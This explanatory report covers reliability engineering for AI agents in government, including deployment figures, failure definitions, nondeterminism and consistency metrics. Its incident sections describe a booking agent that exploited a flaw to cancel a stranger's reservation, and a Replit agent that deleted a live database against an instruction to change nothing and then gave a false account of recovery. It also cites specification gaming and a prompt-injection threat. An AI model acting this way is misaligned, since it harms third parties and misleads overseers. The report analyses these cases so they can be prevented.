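# Reliability engineering for AI agents in high-stakes government work

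## What government AI agents do, and what reliability means

Reliability engineers study how and how often systems fail, and try to make failures rarer and less harmful. They have long worked on machines such as aircraft engines and power supplies, and some now apply the same methods to AI agents. An agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. Governments have adopted agents quickly. By April 2026, US Defense Department staff had built more than 100,000 of them. Mistakes can be more harmful and harder to undo when officials connect agents to classified files, payment systems or physical equipment.

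### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text to take in text and produce more. The model can only write text, so to open a file or send an email, it must write a request for another program to do it.

That other program is the scaffold, the ordinary software around the model. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, reads the output, carries out any request in it, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or time. Tools are the programs that the scaffold can run at the model's request, such as a database search or a form-filler. Memory is what the scaffold keeps from one step, or one day, to the next. Permissions determine which files and tools the agent's account can reach,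 and whether it can make changes or only read.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to act. A chatbot answers the user's question, while an agent can also reply to emails or update software. Both can use the same model, so they differ mostly in their scaffold and permissions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, accordingly treat a deployed AI system as the combination of its data, software, tools, memory and human oversight, and look for failures in all of it.

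### One task, step by step

US Transportation Command moves troops and cargo for the rest of the US military. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, describes how the command seated data scientists beside its operators during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. One tool they built reads incoming State Department cables and picks out those that affect the command's work, such as notice that a country has restricted overflights. The team then combined the tool with data on aircraft and cargo movements. Each morning the commander could ask what had happened in the last 24 hours and, in about 15 seconds, get a summary that included how many movements were late. Four or five people used to spend hours preparing that summary.

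An agent for this job would run roughly as follows (the numbers are invented):

1. The commander types the question. The scaffold joins it to standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends all of this to the model.
2. The model produces a request to search the flight database for the past day. The scaffold confirms that the agent's account may read that database, runs the search and adds the resulting table to the text.
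3. On its next run the model produces a request for the planned arrival times. A small program compares the two tables and returns a count: 14 of 212 flights were late.
4. Another request searches the overnight cables for the word "overflight". Six come back, and one reports that a country will close its airspace on Thursday.
5. The model writes the summary. The scaffold finds no further request in the output, displays the text and stores a copy in memory for the next day.

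An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its steps, including every tool call and its result. Anyone looking for errors needs the trajectory, because the finished summary doesn't show where they arose. If one table uses local time and the other uses Greenwich time, the count of late flights will be wrong, but the summary will read as well as if it were right. If a cable about "transit rights" never uses the word "overflight", a search for that word will miss the cable, and the summary will omit it. The people who used to compile the figures by hand had a fair chance of noticing either problem, but they no longer do that work.

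### What governments use agents for in late 2026

An agent advises when its output goes to a person who decides what to do. It acts when its output directly changes something, such as a record, a payment or a setting. The best-known government deployments of 2026 advise, at least officially.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, is the largest of them. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September a senior official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and that about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day later, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million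 users in one week*. This weekly figure exceeds Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the portal, so one of the two must be out of date or count something else.

Agents became available on the portal in March 2026 with Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets staff build an agent by describing what they want in ordinary language. Google's announcement, *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), lists meeting notes and award submissions as typical work. *Launch of Agent Designer*, from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), adds after-action reports and the analysis of financial data. Breaking Defense reported that staff built 103,000 agents and ran them 1.1 million times in less than five weeks. These agents mostly write drafts, which a human should review before submitting, so their role is advisory. It is unclear whether the people in charge can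 monitor so many agents. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, one intelligence security official conceded that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge.

The portal's models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. Mazol said the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a trial that applies AI to classification itself.

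Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026, is much closer to combat. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the findings into options for commanders within seconds, according to the Department of War's press release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. It builds on work by Palantir, whose Maven Smart System combines military data and speeds up targeting. Agent Network too advises, since according to the press release it "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

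How much that assurance is worth depends on how long a commander has to check an option. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September warned there may be too little time. Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. This rate doesn't prove that anyone skipped a check, since many teams can work in parallel and prepare targets well in advance. But an officer who has one minute to check an option drawn from hundreds of reports can do little more than approve or reject it. The agent's errors then affect the outcome almost as directly as if the agent had acted on its own.

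(US documents since September 2026 often write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", because an executive order requires it. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads Agent Network, has become the Super Intelligence Office. The new term marks no technical milestone, as Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out.)

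Britain's main civilian example, GOV.UK Chat, answers questions about matters such as tax, benefits and visas. It is closer to a chatbot than to an agent because it gives advice but doesn't carry out tasks for citizens. More than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions in two public pilots, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The agency released it in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 (Government Digital Service, 2026). Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has announced another GOV.UK assistant that will start with job seekers.

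The UK government also plans to introduce agents that carry out tasks for people, with a possible national rollout from late 2027. After someone moves house, such an agent could change the address on their digital driving licence, register them with a new doctor and put them on the right electoral roll. A citizen can check an answer from GOV.UK Chat against the official page, but might not discover a wrong entry on the electoral roll until polling day.

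### What a reliability claim contains

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function, for a stated period, under stated conditions. If T is the time of the first failure, reliability over a period t is

R(t) = P(T > t)

under those conditions. For an agent that works on request, the natural clock is the number of tasks. Suppose Transportation Command's morning summary is right on any given day with probability 0.98, and that a failure on one day does not make a failure on another more likely. The chance of 30 good mornings in a row is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent. A supplier could truthfully advertise the first figure, and a commander would live with the second.

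Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence. The failure definition lists what counts as a failure. The operating envelope sets out the users, inputs, tools, permissions and conditions for which the claim holds. The evidence comes from tests before deployment and from monitoring and incident analysis afterwards.

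Someone might claim that the morning summary is 98 percent reliable because it failed on only 4 of 200 mornings. Unless they define failure, nobody knows what the checkers looked for. If the checkers only compared the count of late flights with a manual count, they would have passed a summary that left out an airspace closure.

Suppose they did check for missing cables, but no one recorded the envelope. The 200 mornings may all have been in peacetime, when a dozen cables came in each night. In the first week of a war, hundreds of pages come in from embassies that use different terms for the same restriction, and the old figure doesn't predict how the agent will handle them.

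Evidence can also stop applying after someone has collected it. If the command replaces the model behind the agent, the evidence from the 200 mornings describes a system that no longer exists. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence stays valid only while conditions remain materially unchanged, and that any change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow calls for new tests of the parts it affects. This rule is demanding when suppliers update their models often. Retesting only the affected parts saves work when a single tool changes, but much less when the model changes, because nearly everything an agent does depends on the model.

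There was little evidence of how reliable many of the agents were. The 103,000 agents on GenAI.mil had run 1.1 million sessions, an average of about eleven each. An agent that completes eleven runs without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 24 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

Pan and colleagues also define failure broadly. An agent fails if it reaches the right result through an unauthorised action or a breach of privacy, but succeeds if it recognises that it lacks the information and hands the case to a human. More contentiously, they count a correct answer as a failure when the reasoning behind it is unsound. A lucky result gives no reason to expect the next one to be right, although an official who needs only the answer might still object to calling it a failure. Measurement is the harder problem because, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, the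 reasoning a model writes out may not be the process that produced its answer. A tester who grades the written steps may therefore be grading the wrong thing.

### Capability, security and alignment

Capability is what a system can do, and testers usually express it as an average score on a fixed set of tasks. Pan and colleagues use the example of a maintenance assistant to show how little such a score can reveal. The assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The equipment gets the wrong treatment, although no component appears to have failed in isolation.

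Some criticism of agents is about capability rather than reliability. Defense One cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, who argues that language models can't do sufficiently complex tasks because they perform a limited amount of computation for each word or word fragment. This argument applies most directly to a model working alone, since an agent can use an ordinary program for heavy calculations. It also doesn't address the more common worry that agents sometimes fail at easy tasks they have done correctly before. For example, an agent that has correctly compared two tables of arrival times a hundred times may still mix up the time zones on the next attempt.

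Security means protection against attack and unauthorized access. Agents on GenAI.mil are authorized at Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's standard for cloud systems that handle sensitive unclassified data, and an official told Breaking Defense that this demonstrates rigorous security controls. That may be true, but the authorization does not measure how often an agent omits an important event from an after-action report. Security and reliability overlap because an attacker can cause failures, for instance by hiding instructions in a document the agent will read. Pan and colleagues therefore include adversarial conditions in the operating envelope.

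Alignment is the match between the goal a system pursues and what its operators want. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which turns off security updates to avoid restarts. Such an agent might do this on every run. It would have a flawless record if the failure definition covered only downtime, but would fail every run if the definition also covered disabling a security control. A good failure definition can therefore catch some misalignment, provided that its writers thought of the behaviour beforehand. The more ordinary case is an agent that has the right goal but makes mistakes, such as getting time zones wrong.

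### Severity

Severity is how much harm a failure does, and engineers measure it separately from how often failures occur. Pan and colleagues combine the two in a simple formula, in which a violation is a breach of the system's safety requirements:

risk ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

The second term is the average severity of violations. For example, if an agent botches one travel form in 50 and each error takes up one hour of staff time, the expected loss is 0.02 hours per form. If another agent handles confidential files and fails once in 10,000 tasks, but each failure takes 20,000 hours to investigate and repair, the expected loss is 2 hours per task. That is 100 times as much, although the second agent fails 200 times less often.

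The second agent is also harder to test. A trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of producing no failures. Pan and colleagues note that this pattern of mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones is common among agents. With this pattern, an average from a short trial will usually be too low, because the trial contains none of the failures that matter most.

An agent's mistakes are more severe when it handles secrets, because a leak can't be undone once someone has read the document. A mistaken payment may pass through several accounts before anyone notices, and the agency may never recover the money. An agent that controls machinery can also cause physical harm. If it opens the wrong valve, it can injure people, and restoring the software to its earlier state doesn't undo their injuries.

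## How agents fail differently from conventional software

Engineers have a settled routine for gaining confidence in ordinary software. They write down what a program should do, run it on test cases, fix the faults they find and release it. This routine, called assurance, lets people rely on a program that they have tried on only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. It rests on five assumptions:

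1. The same input gives the same output, so a test that passes once will pass again.
2. Code specifies the program's behaviour, so a reviewer can work out what will happen in cases nobody has tested.
3. Engineers can trace a fault to a component and repair it there.
4. Failures tend to be visible, so users report what the tests missed.
5. Test evidence lasts until someone changes the system.

The argument for treating agents differently is that they weaken all five assumptions. If this is right, an agency that tests an agent the way it tests a payroll program will trust it more than the tests justify. But ordinary software has never fully met these assumptions either, so the argument depends on how much agents add to problems engineers already had.

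### The same input gives the same output

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is a setting called the temperature, and lowering it moves probability towards the token with the highest score. A small program called the decoder then picks one token at random according to these probabilities.

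*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent choosing among four actions. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order 63.7 percent of the time, escalates the case 20.2 percent, asks a clarifying question 14.2 percent and denies the request 1.9 percent. About one customer in 50 is therefore refused, even though refusing had the lowest score. At a temperature of 0.5, the agent looks up the order 87 percent of the time and almost never refuses.

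In a chatbot, a different token often means only a different wording. In an agent it can mean a different tool call. The result of that call goes into the text for the next step, so two runs that began identically can drift far apart. If an agent made 20 choices and took its favourite option with probability 0.869 each time, it would take the favourite throughout in only about 6 percent of runs. (Many real choices are more lopsided than this, and many of the alternatives are harmless.)

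Outputs vary even at a temperature of zero, a setting that removes the random draw by making the decoder always take the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to computer arithmetic and to how servers divide their work.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 and rounds 1,004 to 1,000. It adds another 4 and again gets 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real machines keep more digits, but a model performs an enormous number of additions for each token, and their order slightly alters the scores.

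A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other users' requests can alter the last digits of the scores a model uses to choose each token. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one ranks first, and all the later text can change with it. Many engineers had attributed the varying order to parallel processors finishing at unpredictable moments, but when Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical to the last bit every time. The lab also sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs, according to lecture slides from UNC Charlotte. After the lab fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 outputs matched.

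This result is also the best objection to the argument, since it suggests that the variation is an engineering choice that suppliers could reverse. Suppliers have started to, with incomplete success. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call inference deterministic if the same model, set-up, prompt and random-number state produce scores that are identical to the last bit, whatever else the server is doing. They tested vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running models that each have a mode meant to achieve this. When they varied the batch for one small model, Llama 3.1-8B, vLLM's ordinary mode gave identical scores in only 177 of 296 comparisons, while its special mode matched in all 296. With another small model, Gemma3-4B, all four special configurations they tried produced mismatches in every category of test. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the words, and Qin and colleagues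 don't treat each one as a bug. They also built their own engine, which matched in every comparison but ran more slowly than the ordinary modes.

Suppliers might not offer deterministic output, mainly because it slows their servers. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server was handling 11 requests at once, and its total speed fell by 56 percent when just one of them needed deterministic output, because the slower arithmetic applied to the whole batch.

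Being able to replay a run exactly could still be worth the drawbacks for a government office, mostly after something has gone wrong. If investigators have saved the prompt, the settings and the result of every tool call, they can reproduce the failed run exactly. They can then change one sentence of the instructions, and any difference in the output will have come from that change. But a live run also depends on outside data, and as Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing the random seed doesn't stop a database row or a web page from changing.

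Deterministic inference can still produce incorrect output, and Qin and colleagues leave correctness out of their definition. An agent that misreads a certain kind of surname would misread it for every claimant who has one, though a fault that appears every time is easier to find. Exact repetition also matters less in use than in a laboratory. Transportation Command's overnight cables are different every morning, so a perfectly repeatable agent can handle Monday's correctly and still fail on Tuesday's. Unrepeatable faults already existed in conventional programs whose parts run at the same time and occasionally interfere with each other, but agents vary much more.

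### Code specifies the behaviour

A payroll program contains a line that sets the overtime rate, and a reviewer can read that line and predict someone's pay even in a case nobody tested. An agent's instructions are ordinary sentences, but how the agent acts on them depends on billions of numbers set during training rather than on code that someone wrote, so a reviewer has no comparable line to read.

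The gap matters most when an agent meets the wording of its task in a way that defeats the purpose, for example by turning off security updates to maximise uptime. This is known as specification gaming.

A case from Australia became widely known in August 2026. A man whom the press called Andrew was using OpenClaw, a program that runs an AI model as a personal assistant, to book gym classes. The agent found that it could book classes further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's reply, which said it had discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", and had moved Andrew up to third. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that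 when Andrew asked the agent to undo the change, it answered that it couldn't put the other customer back.

A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, presents the case as an example of specification gaming, but the label fits only loosely. Andrew had asked to go to the top of a queue, and one person can hardly move up a queue unless others move down or leave. He didn't say that the method should be fair to the other customers, which any human assistant would have taken for granted. He had also asked whether the move was possible, and the agent answered by trying it on a real person.

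The evidence is thin too. Information Age reports that many readers doubted the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. The Directorate's notice relies on the same news report by ABC, the public broadcaster, so it doesn't confirm the events independently. Accounts also differ on how far ahead the agent booked: several weeks in the one Schneier quotes, but months in Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). The behaviour is plausible, however. Pan and colleagues cite several cyber security tests in 2026 in which agents got past their containment and affected real systems.

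The decisive defect was in conventional software. The gym's system should have checked who owned a reservation before cancelling it, and a competent code review would have caught the omission. But the flaw had done no known harm until an agent went looking for it. A fixed booking script would have requested a place, received a refusal and stopped, because nobody had written a line telling it to try cancelling other people's bookings. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading laboratories usually refuse such behaviour. Testers can estimate how often a model refuses, whereas they can read a script's limits in its code.

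A stronger reply is that engineers can restore the specification by placing fixed rules around the model. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted service account. Ordinary code outside the model, known as a policy gate, then allows or blocks each action, so a reviewer can again read what the agent will never do. But the gate can't determine which of the permitted actions the agent should take. For example, it can stop an agent from deleting a cable but can't make the agent notice that the cable is important.

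### Engineers can trace a fault to a component

When an ordinary program fails, an engineer can usually reproduce the failure, find the faulty line, correct it and confirm that the case now works. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies describe why this can be difficult when several agents share a job such as approving payments. One agent plans, another retrieves records and a third makes the payment. Each makes small decisions based on limited information, and each may keep its own log. If the wrong person receives the money, it may be hard to tell which decision caused the error.

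Pan and colleagues offer a method for such cases, which sorts failures into four levels:

- **Component:** the model, the data, the retrieval system or a tool goes wrong. Typical controls are validation and checks on sources.
- **Operational loop:** the individual outputs may look plausible, but the agent picks the wrong tool, skips a check, retries endlessly or fails to stop. Controls include fixed sequences of steps, rollback and escalation to a person.
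- **Conduct:** the agent's actions violate requirements of authorisation, honesty, privacy, safety, reversibility or oversight. The remedies are narrow permissions, independent policy gates and a means of shutting the agent down.
- **Network and governance:** the connections between agents, or the arrangements for supervising them, let errors spread. Here the controls are independent verification and circuit breakers, which halt the work when errors start to cascade.

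The loop and conduct levels are easy to confuse. An agent can complete every required check and still email a file to someone with no right to see it, which is a failure of conduct alone. If it skips a check but happens to do nothing unauthorised, the failure is only in its loop.

One of the best-known agent failures shows how the levels combine. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a US company whose product writes and runs code from plain-language requests. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him a rollback could not restore the data, but when he tried one, it worked.

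| Level | Replit, July 2025 | Booking system, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The model produced a false statement about recovery | The booking software didn't check who owned a reservation |
| Operational loop | The agent ran a destructive command without pausing for confirmation | The agent tried an irreversible action on a real customer |
| Conduct | It broke an explicit instruction to change nothing | It removed a stranger whose place it had no authority to touch |
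| Network and governance | The platform gave it access to live data, and nobody had to approve a deletion | Nobody had to approve actions that affected other people |

Both incidents involve all four levels, so the scheme doesn't single out a cause. Pan and colleagues expect this of severe incidents and regard the levels as complementary. The scheme is more useful for choosing repairs, because it discourages investigators from stopping at "the model made a mistake". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones, make restoring backups easier and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing code. These measures didn't require a better model, and they would have limited the damage whatever caused the deletion.

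What prompted the command is still unclear. When Lemkin asked, the agent wrote that it had panicked when it saw empty query results, and newspapers printed this as a confession. But the model generated that explanation afterwards and, like any reasoning a model writes out, it may not reflect what produced the command.

Large conventional systems can be hard to diagnose too, and an agent leaves a trajectory in fairly readable language. A complete trajectory often identifies the step at which a run went wrong, but the effects of a fix are harder to determine for an agent than for conventional software. An engineer who corrects a faulty line of code can usually say which cases the correction affects. After rewording an agent's instructions or retraining the model, the engineer can see that the failed case now passes but has no comparable way to work out what else has changed.

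### Failures tend to be visible

Conventional programs often fail visibly, by crashing, printing an error message or rejecting a badly formed date. An agent that lacks a fact may make up a plausible one. Pan and colleagues mention a report by the consultancy Deloitte for the Australian government that contained references to nonexistent works and a made-up quotation from a court, apparently generated by AI. No software flagged the errors, since the document was complete and properly formatted. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that their tools may act outside the monitored area.

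The strongest counterexample is Horizon, a conventional accounting system that Britain's Post Office began introducing in its branches in 1999. It was built by ICL, later part of Fujitsu, and its bugs made accounts show shortfalls that did not exist. In 2015 a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash when the screen appeared to freeze. The sub-postmaster pressed a key repeatedly, and Horizon recorded the transfer three extra times, so the accounts appeared to be £24,000 short. The Post Office treated such shortfalls as theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015 British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters in cases that relied on Horizon data. In 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs had caused such discrepancies on many occasions.

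Horizon shows that conventional software, like agents, can fail silently, and that whether a failure is visible depends on who is looking. Sub-postmasters saw the shortfalls at once, and many called the helpline about them. But the organisation that owned the system didn't believe them, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. In Pan and colleagues' terms, a governance failure turned a component failure into a catastrophe, with no agent involved.

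An agent's errors can still be harder to detect and trace than Horizon's. A false shortfall shows up as a number that doesn't match the cash in the drawer, but when an agent leaves an airspace closure out of a summary, the reader has nothing to compare it with. Horizon's errors also came from persistent defects. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and once the claimants' experts could read it, they could match complaints from different branches to the same defect. Two omissions by an agent may not share a defect that anyone could log.

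### Test evidence lasts until someone changes the system

An agent's test results can become outdated even if the office that runs it changes nothing. The owner of a conventional program can confirm that its code is the same as when it was last tested. The same check on an agent's scaffold would miss an update to the model on the supplier's servers, growth in the agent's memory, or changes to the web pages it reads.

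The case of Knight Capital, one of the largest share traders in the United States, shows the danger of trusting the assumption too far even for conventional software. A 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, describes what happened. Knight's trading software still contained an old function, Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signalled to the function when an order was complete, and didn't retest Power Peg afterwards. In 2012 its programmers added a new feature that reused Power Peg's old activation switch. A technician then installed the new code on seven servers but missed the eighth.

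When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server began sending orders with no mechanism to stop it. Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Before the opening, its systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. During the incident, engineers removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

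Fixed code can fail as fast as any agent, and evidence about it can be out of date for seven years before anyone notices. In Knight Capital's case, however, someone had changed the system, and investigators could identify and date each change. Knight could have prevented the loss by retesting in 2005 or by comparing the eight servers before the market opened. These old precautions still work for an agent's tools and scaffold, but not for a hosted model if the customer can't inspect it and the supplier doesn't announce every update. A contract that fixes the model version would solve much of this problem, though the agent's memory and the documents it reads would still change.

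### Differences of degree and of kind

Four of the five differences are mainly matters of degree. Deterministic inference can restore much of the lost repeatability, and engineers can use complete logs to find the step at which a run failed. Horizon and Knight Capital show that silent failures and stale evidence were serious problems before anyone used agents. Agencies can address all four differences by doing more of what good engineers already do, such as repeating runs, keeping fuller records, checking results independently and retesting often. This requires no new principle, although the extra work may make some uses of agents uneconomic.

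Specifying an agent differs in kind from specifying software that people write by hand. Trained fraud detectors, which banks have used for decades, also follow rules that nobody wrote, but they return a score and can't choose what to do next. An agent chooses its own means to an end, from a set of actions that its designers never listed. Reviewers therefore can't tell how it will behave in untested cases, and engineers who fix one fault can't tell which others they have removed or introduced. Better engineering of the model may make bad choices rarer, as Steinberger suggests it already has, but showing that they are rare requires statistical evidence.

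An agency can still get the guarantees of conventional software for any rule it enforces in ordinary code, such as permissions, spending limits and the requirement that a person approve a deletion. An official deciding how far to trust an agent should therefore ask which harms that code prevents, and how often the agent makes mistakes in the actions the code still allows.

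## Consistency and robustness: the same task twice, and under changed conditions

Testers usually run an agent once on each task and report its accuracy, the share of tasks it completes. Researchers at Princeton University told NIST, the US standards agency, that benchmarks, the public test sets on which suppliers compete, measure almost nothing else. But one run per task can't show how consistent or robust an agent is. Consistency is how closely its outcomes and steps match when it repeats a task. Robustness is how well its performance holds up when wording, data formats or tools change, or when tools fail.

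### Two agents with the same accuracy

Two agents that decide benefit claims could each be 90 percent accurate but err in different ways. A steady agent always gets the same tenth of claims wrong, such as those from people with income abroad, while an erratic agent has a one-in-ten chance of error on every claim.

Testers can tell these agents apart by repeating tasks and calculating two measures. If p is the chance of success on a given task, and runs are independent, then

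pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = average over tasks of p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. A steady agent that always succeeds on the same 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 0.90 on both, however large k is. An erratic agent that has an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt scores above 0.9999999 on pass@8 but only 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, on pass^8.

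A high pass@k is useful when someone can pick out the good attempt, as programmers can when they run tests on several versions of a program. But a benefits office decides each claim once. If eight people with identical circumstances applied, the erratic agent would decide all eight claims correctly only 43 percent of the time.

An agency can work with the steady agent because its errors form a pattern. After seeing a few dozen of them, staff can write a rule in ordinary code that sends every claim with foreign income to a person, and the agent will decide all the remaining claims correctly. No such rule exists for the erratic agent, so staff would have to check every claim to find its errors. Even if it decides a claim correctly today, it may get the same claim wrong tomorrow.

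The steady agent is worse in one respect, since its errors always affect the same people until somebody notices. Repetition also improves only the erratic agent. If the office ran it five times on each claim and took the majority decision, it would be right 99.1 percent of the time. But this costs five times as much, and it works only if the agent proposes decisions without carrying them out, because more runs can't undo a payment it has already sent.

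Real agents fall between these extremes. τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, introduced the measure pass^k. In early tests on its retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a success rate of 60.4 percent on a single attempt and 38.3 percent when all four of four attempts had to succeed. If it had failed at random, the second figure would have been 13 percent.

### Measures of consistency

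Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose measures of consistency that run from 0 to 1. Outcome consistency depends on whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail:

C_out = (1/T) Σ_t (2p̂_t − 1)²

T is the number of tasks, and p̂_t is the share of runs on task t that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in 3 of 5 runs scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. Four successes score 0.36, and five score 1. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p̂(1 − p̂), which peaks at 0.25 when successes and failures are equally common. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p̂ − 1)².

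Five failures in five runs also score 1, so outcome consistency means little without accuracy. New York City's official chatbot gave illegal business advice, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a consistency test would have revealed different answers to users who asked the same question. That would have been a useful warning, but the chatbot would have scored 1 if it had given everyone the same illegal answer.

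An earlier version of the paper calculated this measure incorrectly. It divided an estimate of the variance by p̂(1 − p̂), which is slightly smaller, so with five runs the ratio was 1.25 for every task with mixed results. Subtracting that from 1 gave a negative number, which the software replaced with zero. An agent that succeeded four times in five therefore scored no better than one that succeeded three times. Four readers pointed out the mistake, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard where the group publishes its scores. The preprint's outcome-consistency figures are therefore too low. The dashboard's *Methodology* page still gives the faulty formula.

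Trajectory consistency compares the steps of successful runs. One version ignores their order and looks only at the mix of actions. If P and Q are the shares of each type of action in two runs, and M is the average of P and Q, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

This quantity, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when the two mixes of actions are identical. The score is 1 minus its average over all pairs of runs. The other version accounts for order. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into the other run's, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the average over all pairs from 1.

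Suppose Transportation Command's morning-summary agent searches the flights, then the schedules, compares the two tables and finally searches the cables. The next day it searches the cables first, then does the rest in the same order. The actions are the same, so the runs score 1 on the measure that ignores order. Moving one action takes a deletion and an insertion, so they score 1 − 2/4 = 0.5 on the measure that includes order. The difference is harmless for this summary, but it matters a great deal whether an agent that makes payments checks identity before or after it pays.

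Resource consistency measures how much an agent's cost, running time and number of tool calls vary across runs of the same task. Testers divide the standard deviation of each by its mean, average the results and take exp(−average). If the standard deviations average 20 percent of the mean, the score is 0.82, and if they average 100 percent, it is 0.37. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request, which would make it hard for an office to budget.

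### Measures of robustness

All the robustness measures have the same form:

R = min(accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, 1)

Testers measure fault robustness by making some tool calls fail, for example by timing out. They measure environment robustness by changing formats without changing meaning, so that a database returns "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". They measure prompt robustness by rewording the request. An agent that completes 80 percent of tasks normally and 72 percent after rewording has a prompt robustness score of 0.90, the ratio of the two rates.

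Because the formula compares totals, it can hide changes in individual cases. An agent that fails ten tasks it used to complete, and completes ten it used to fail, scores 1. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that two citizens who word the same request differently will get the same result. Weak agents can also score well because they have little accuracy to lose.

### How the study worked

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and an answer counts only if it matches the correct one. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative. It talks to a simulated passenger, looks up and changes bookings, and succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

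The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned set lists the problems. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to break the airline's policy, for instance by cancelling a flight that was ineligible for cancellation, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Some tasks were ambiguous, and some asked for bookings on dates that had already passed.

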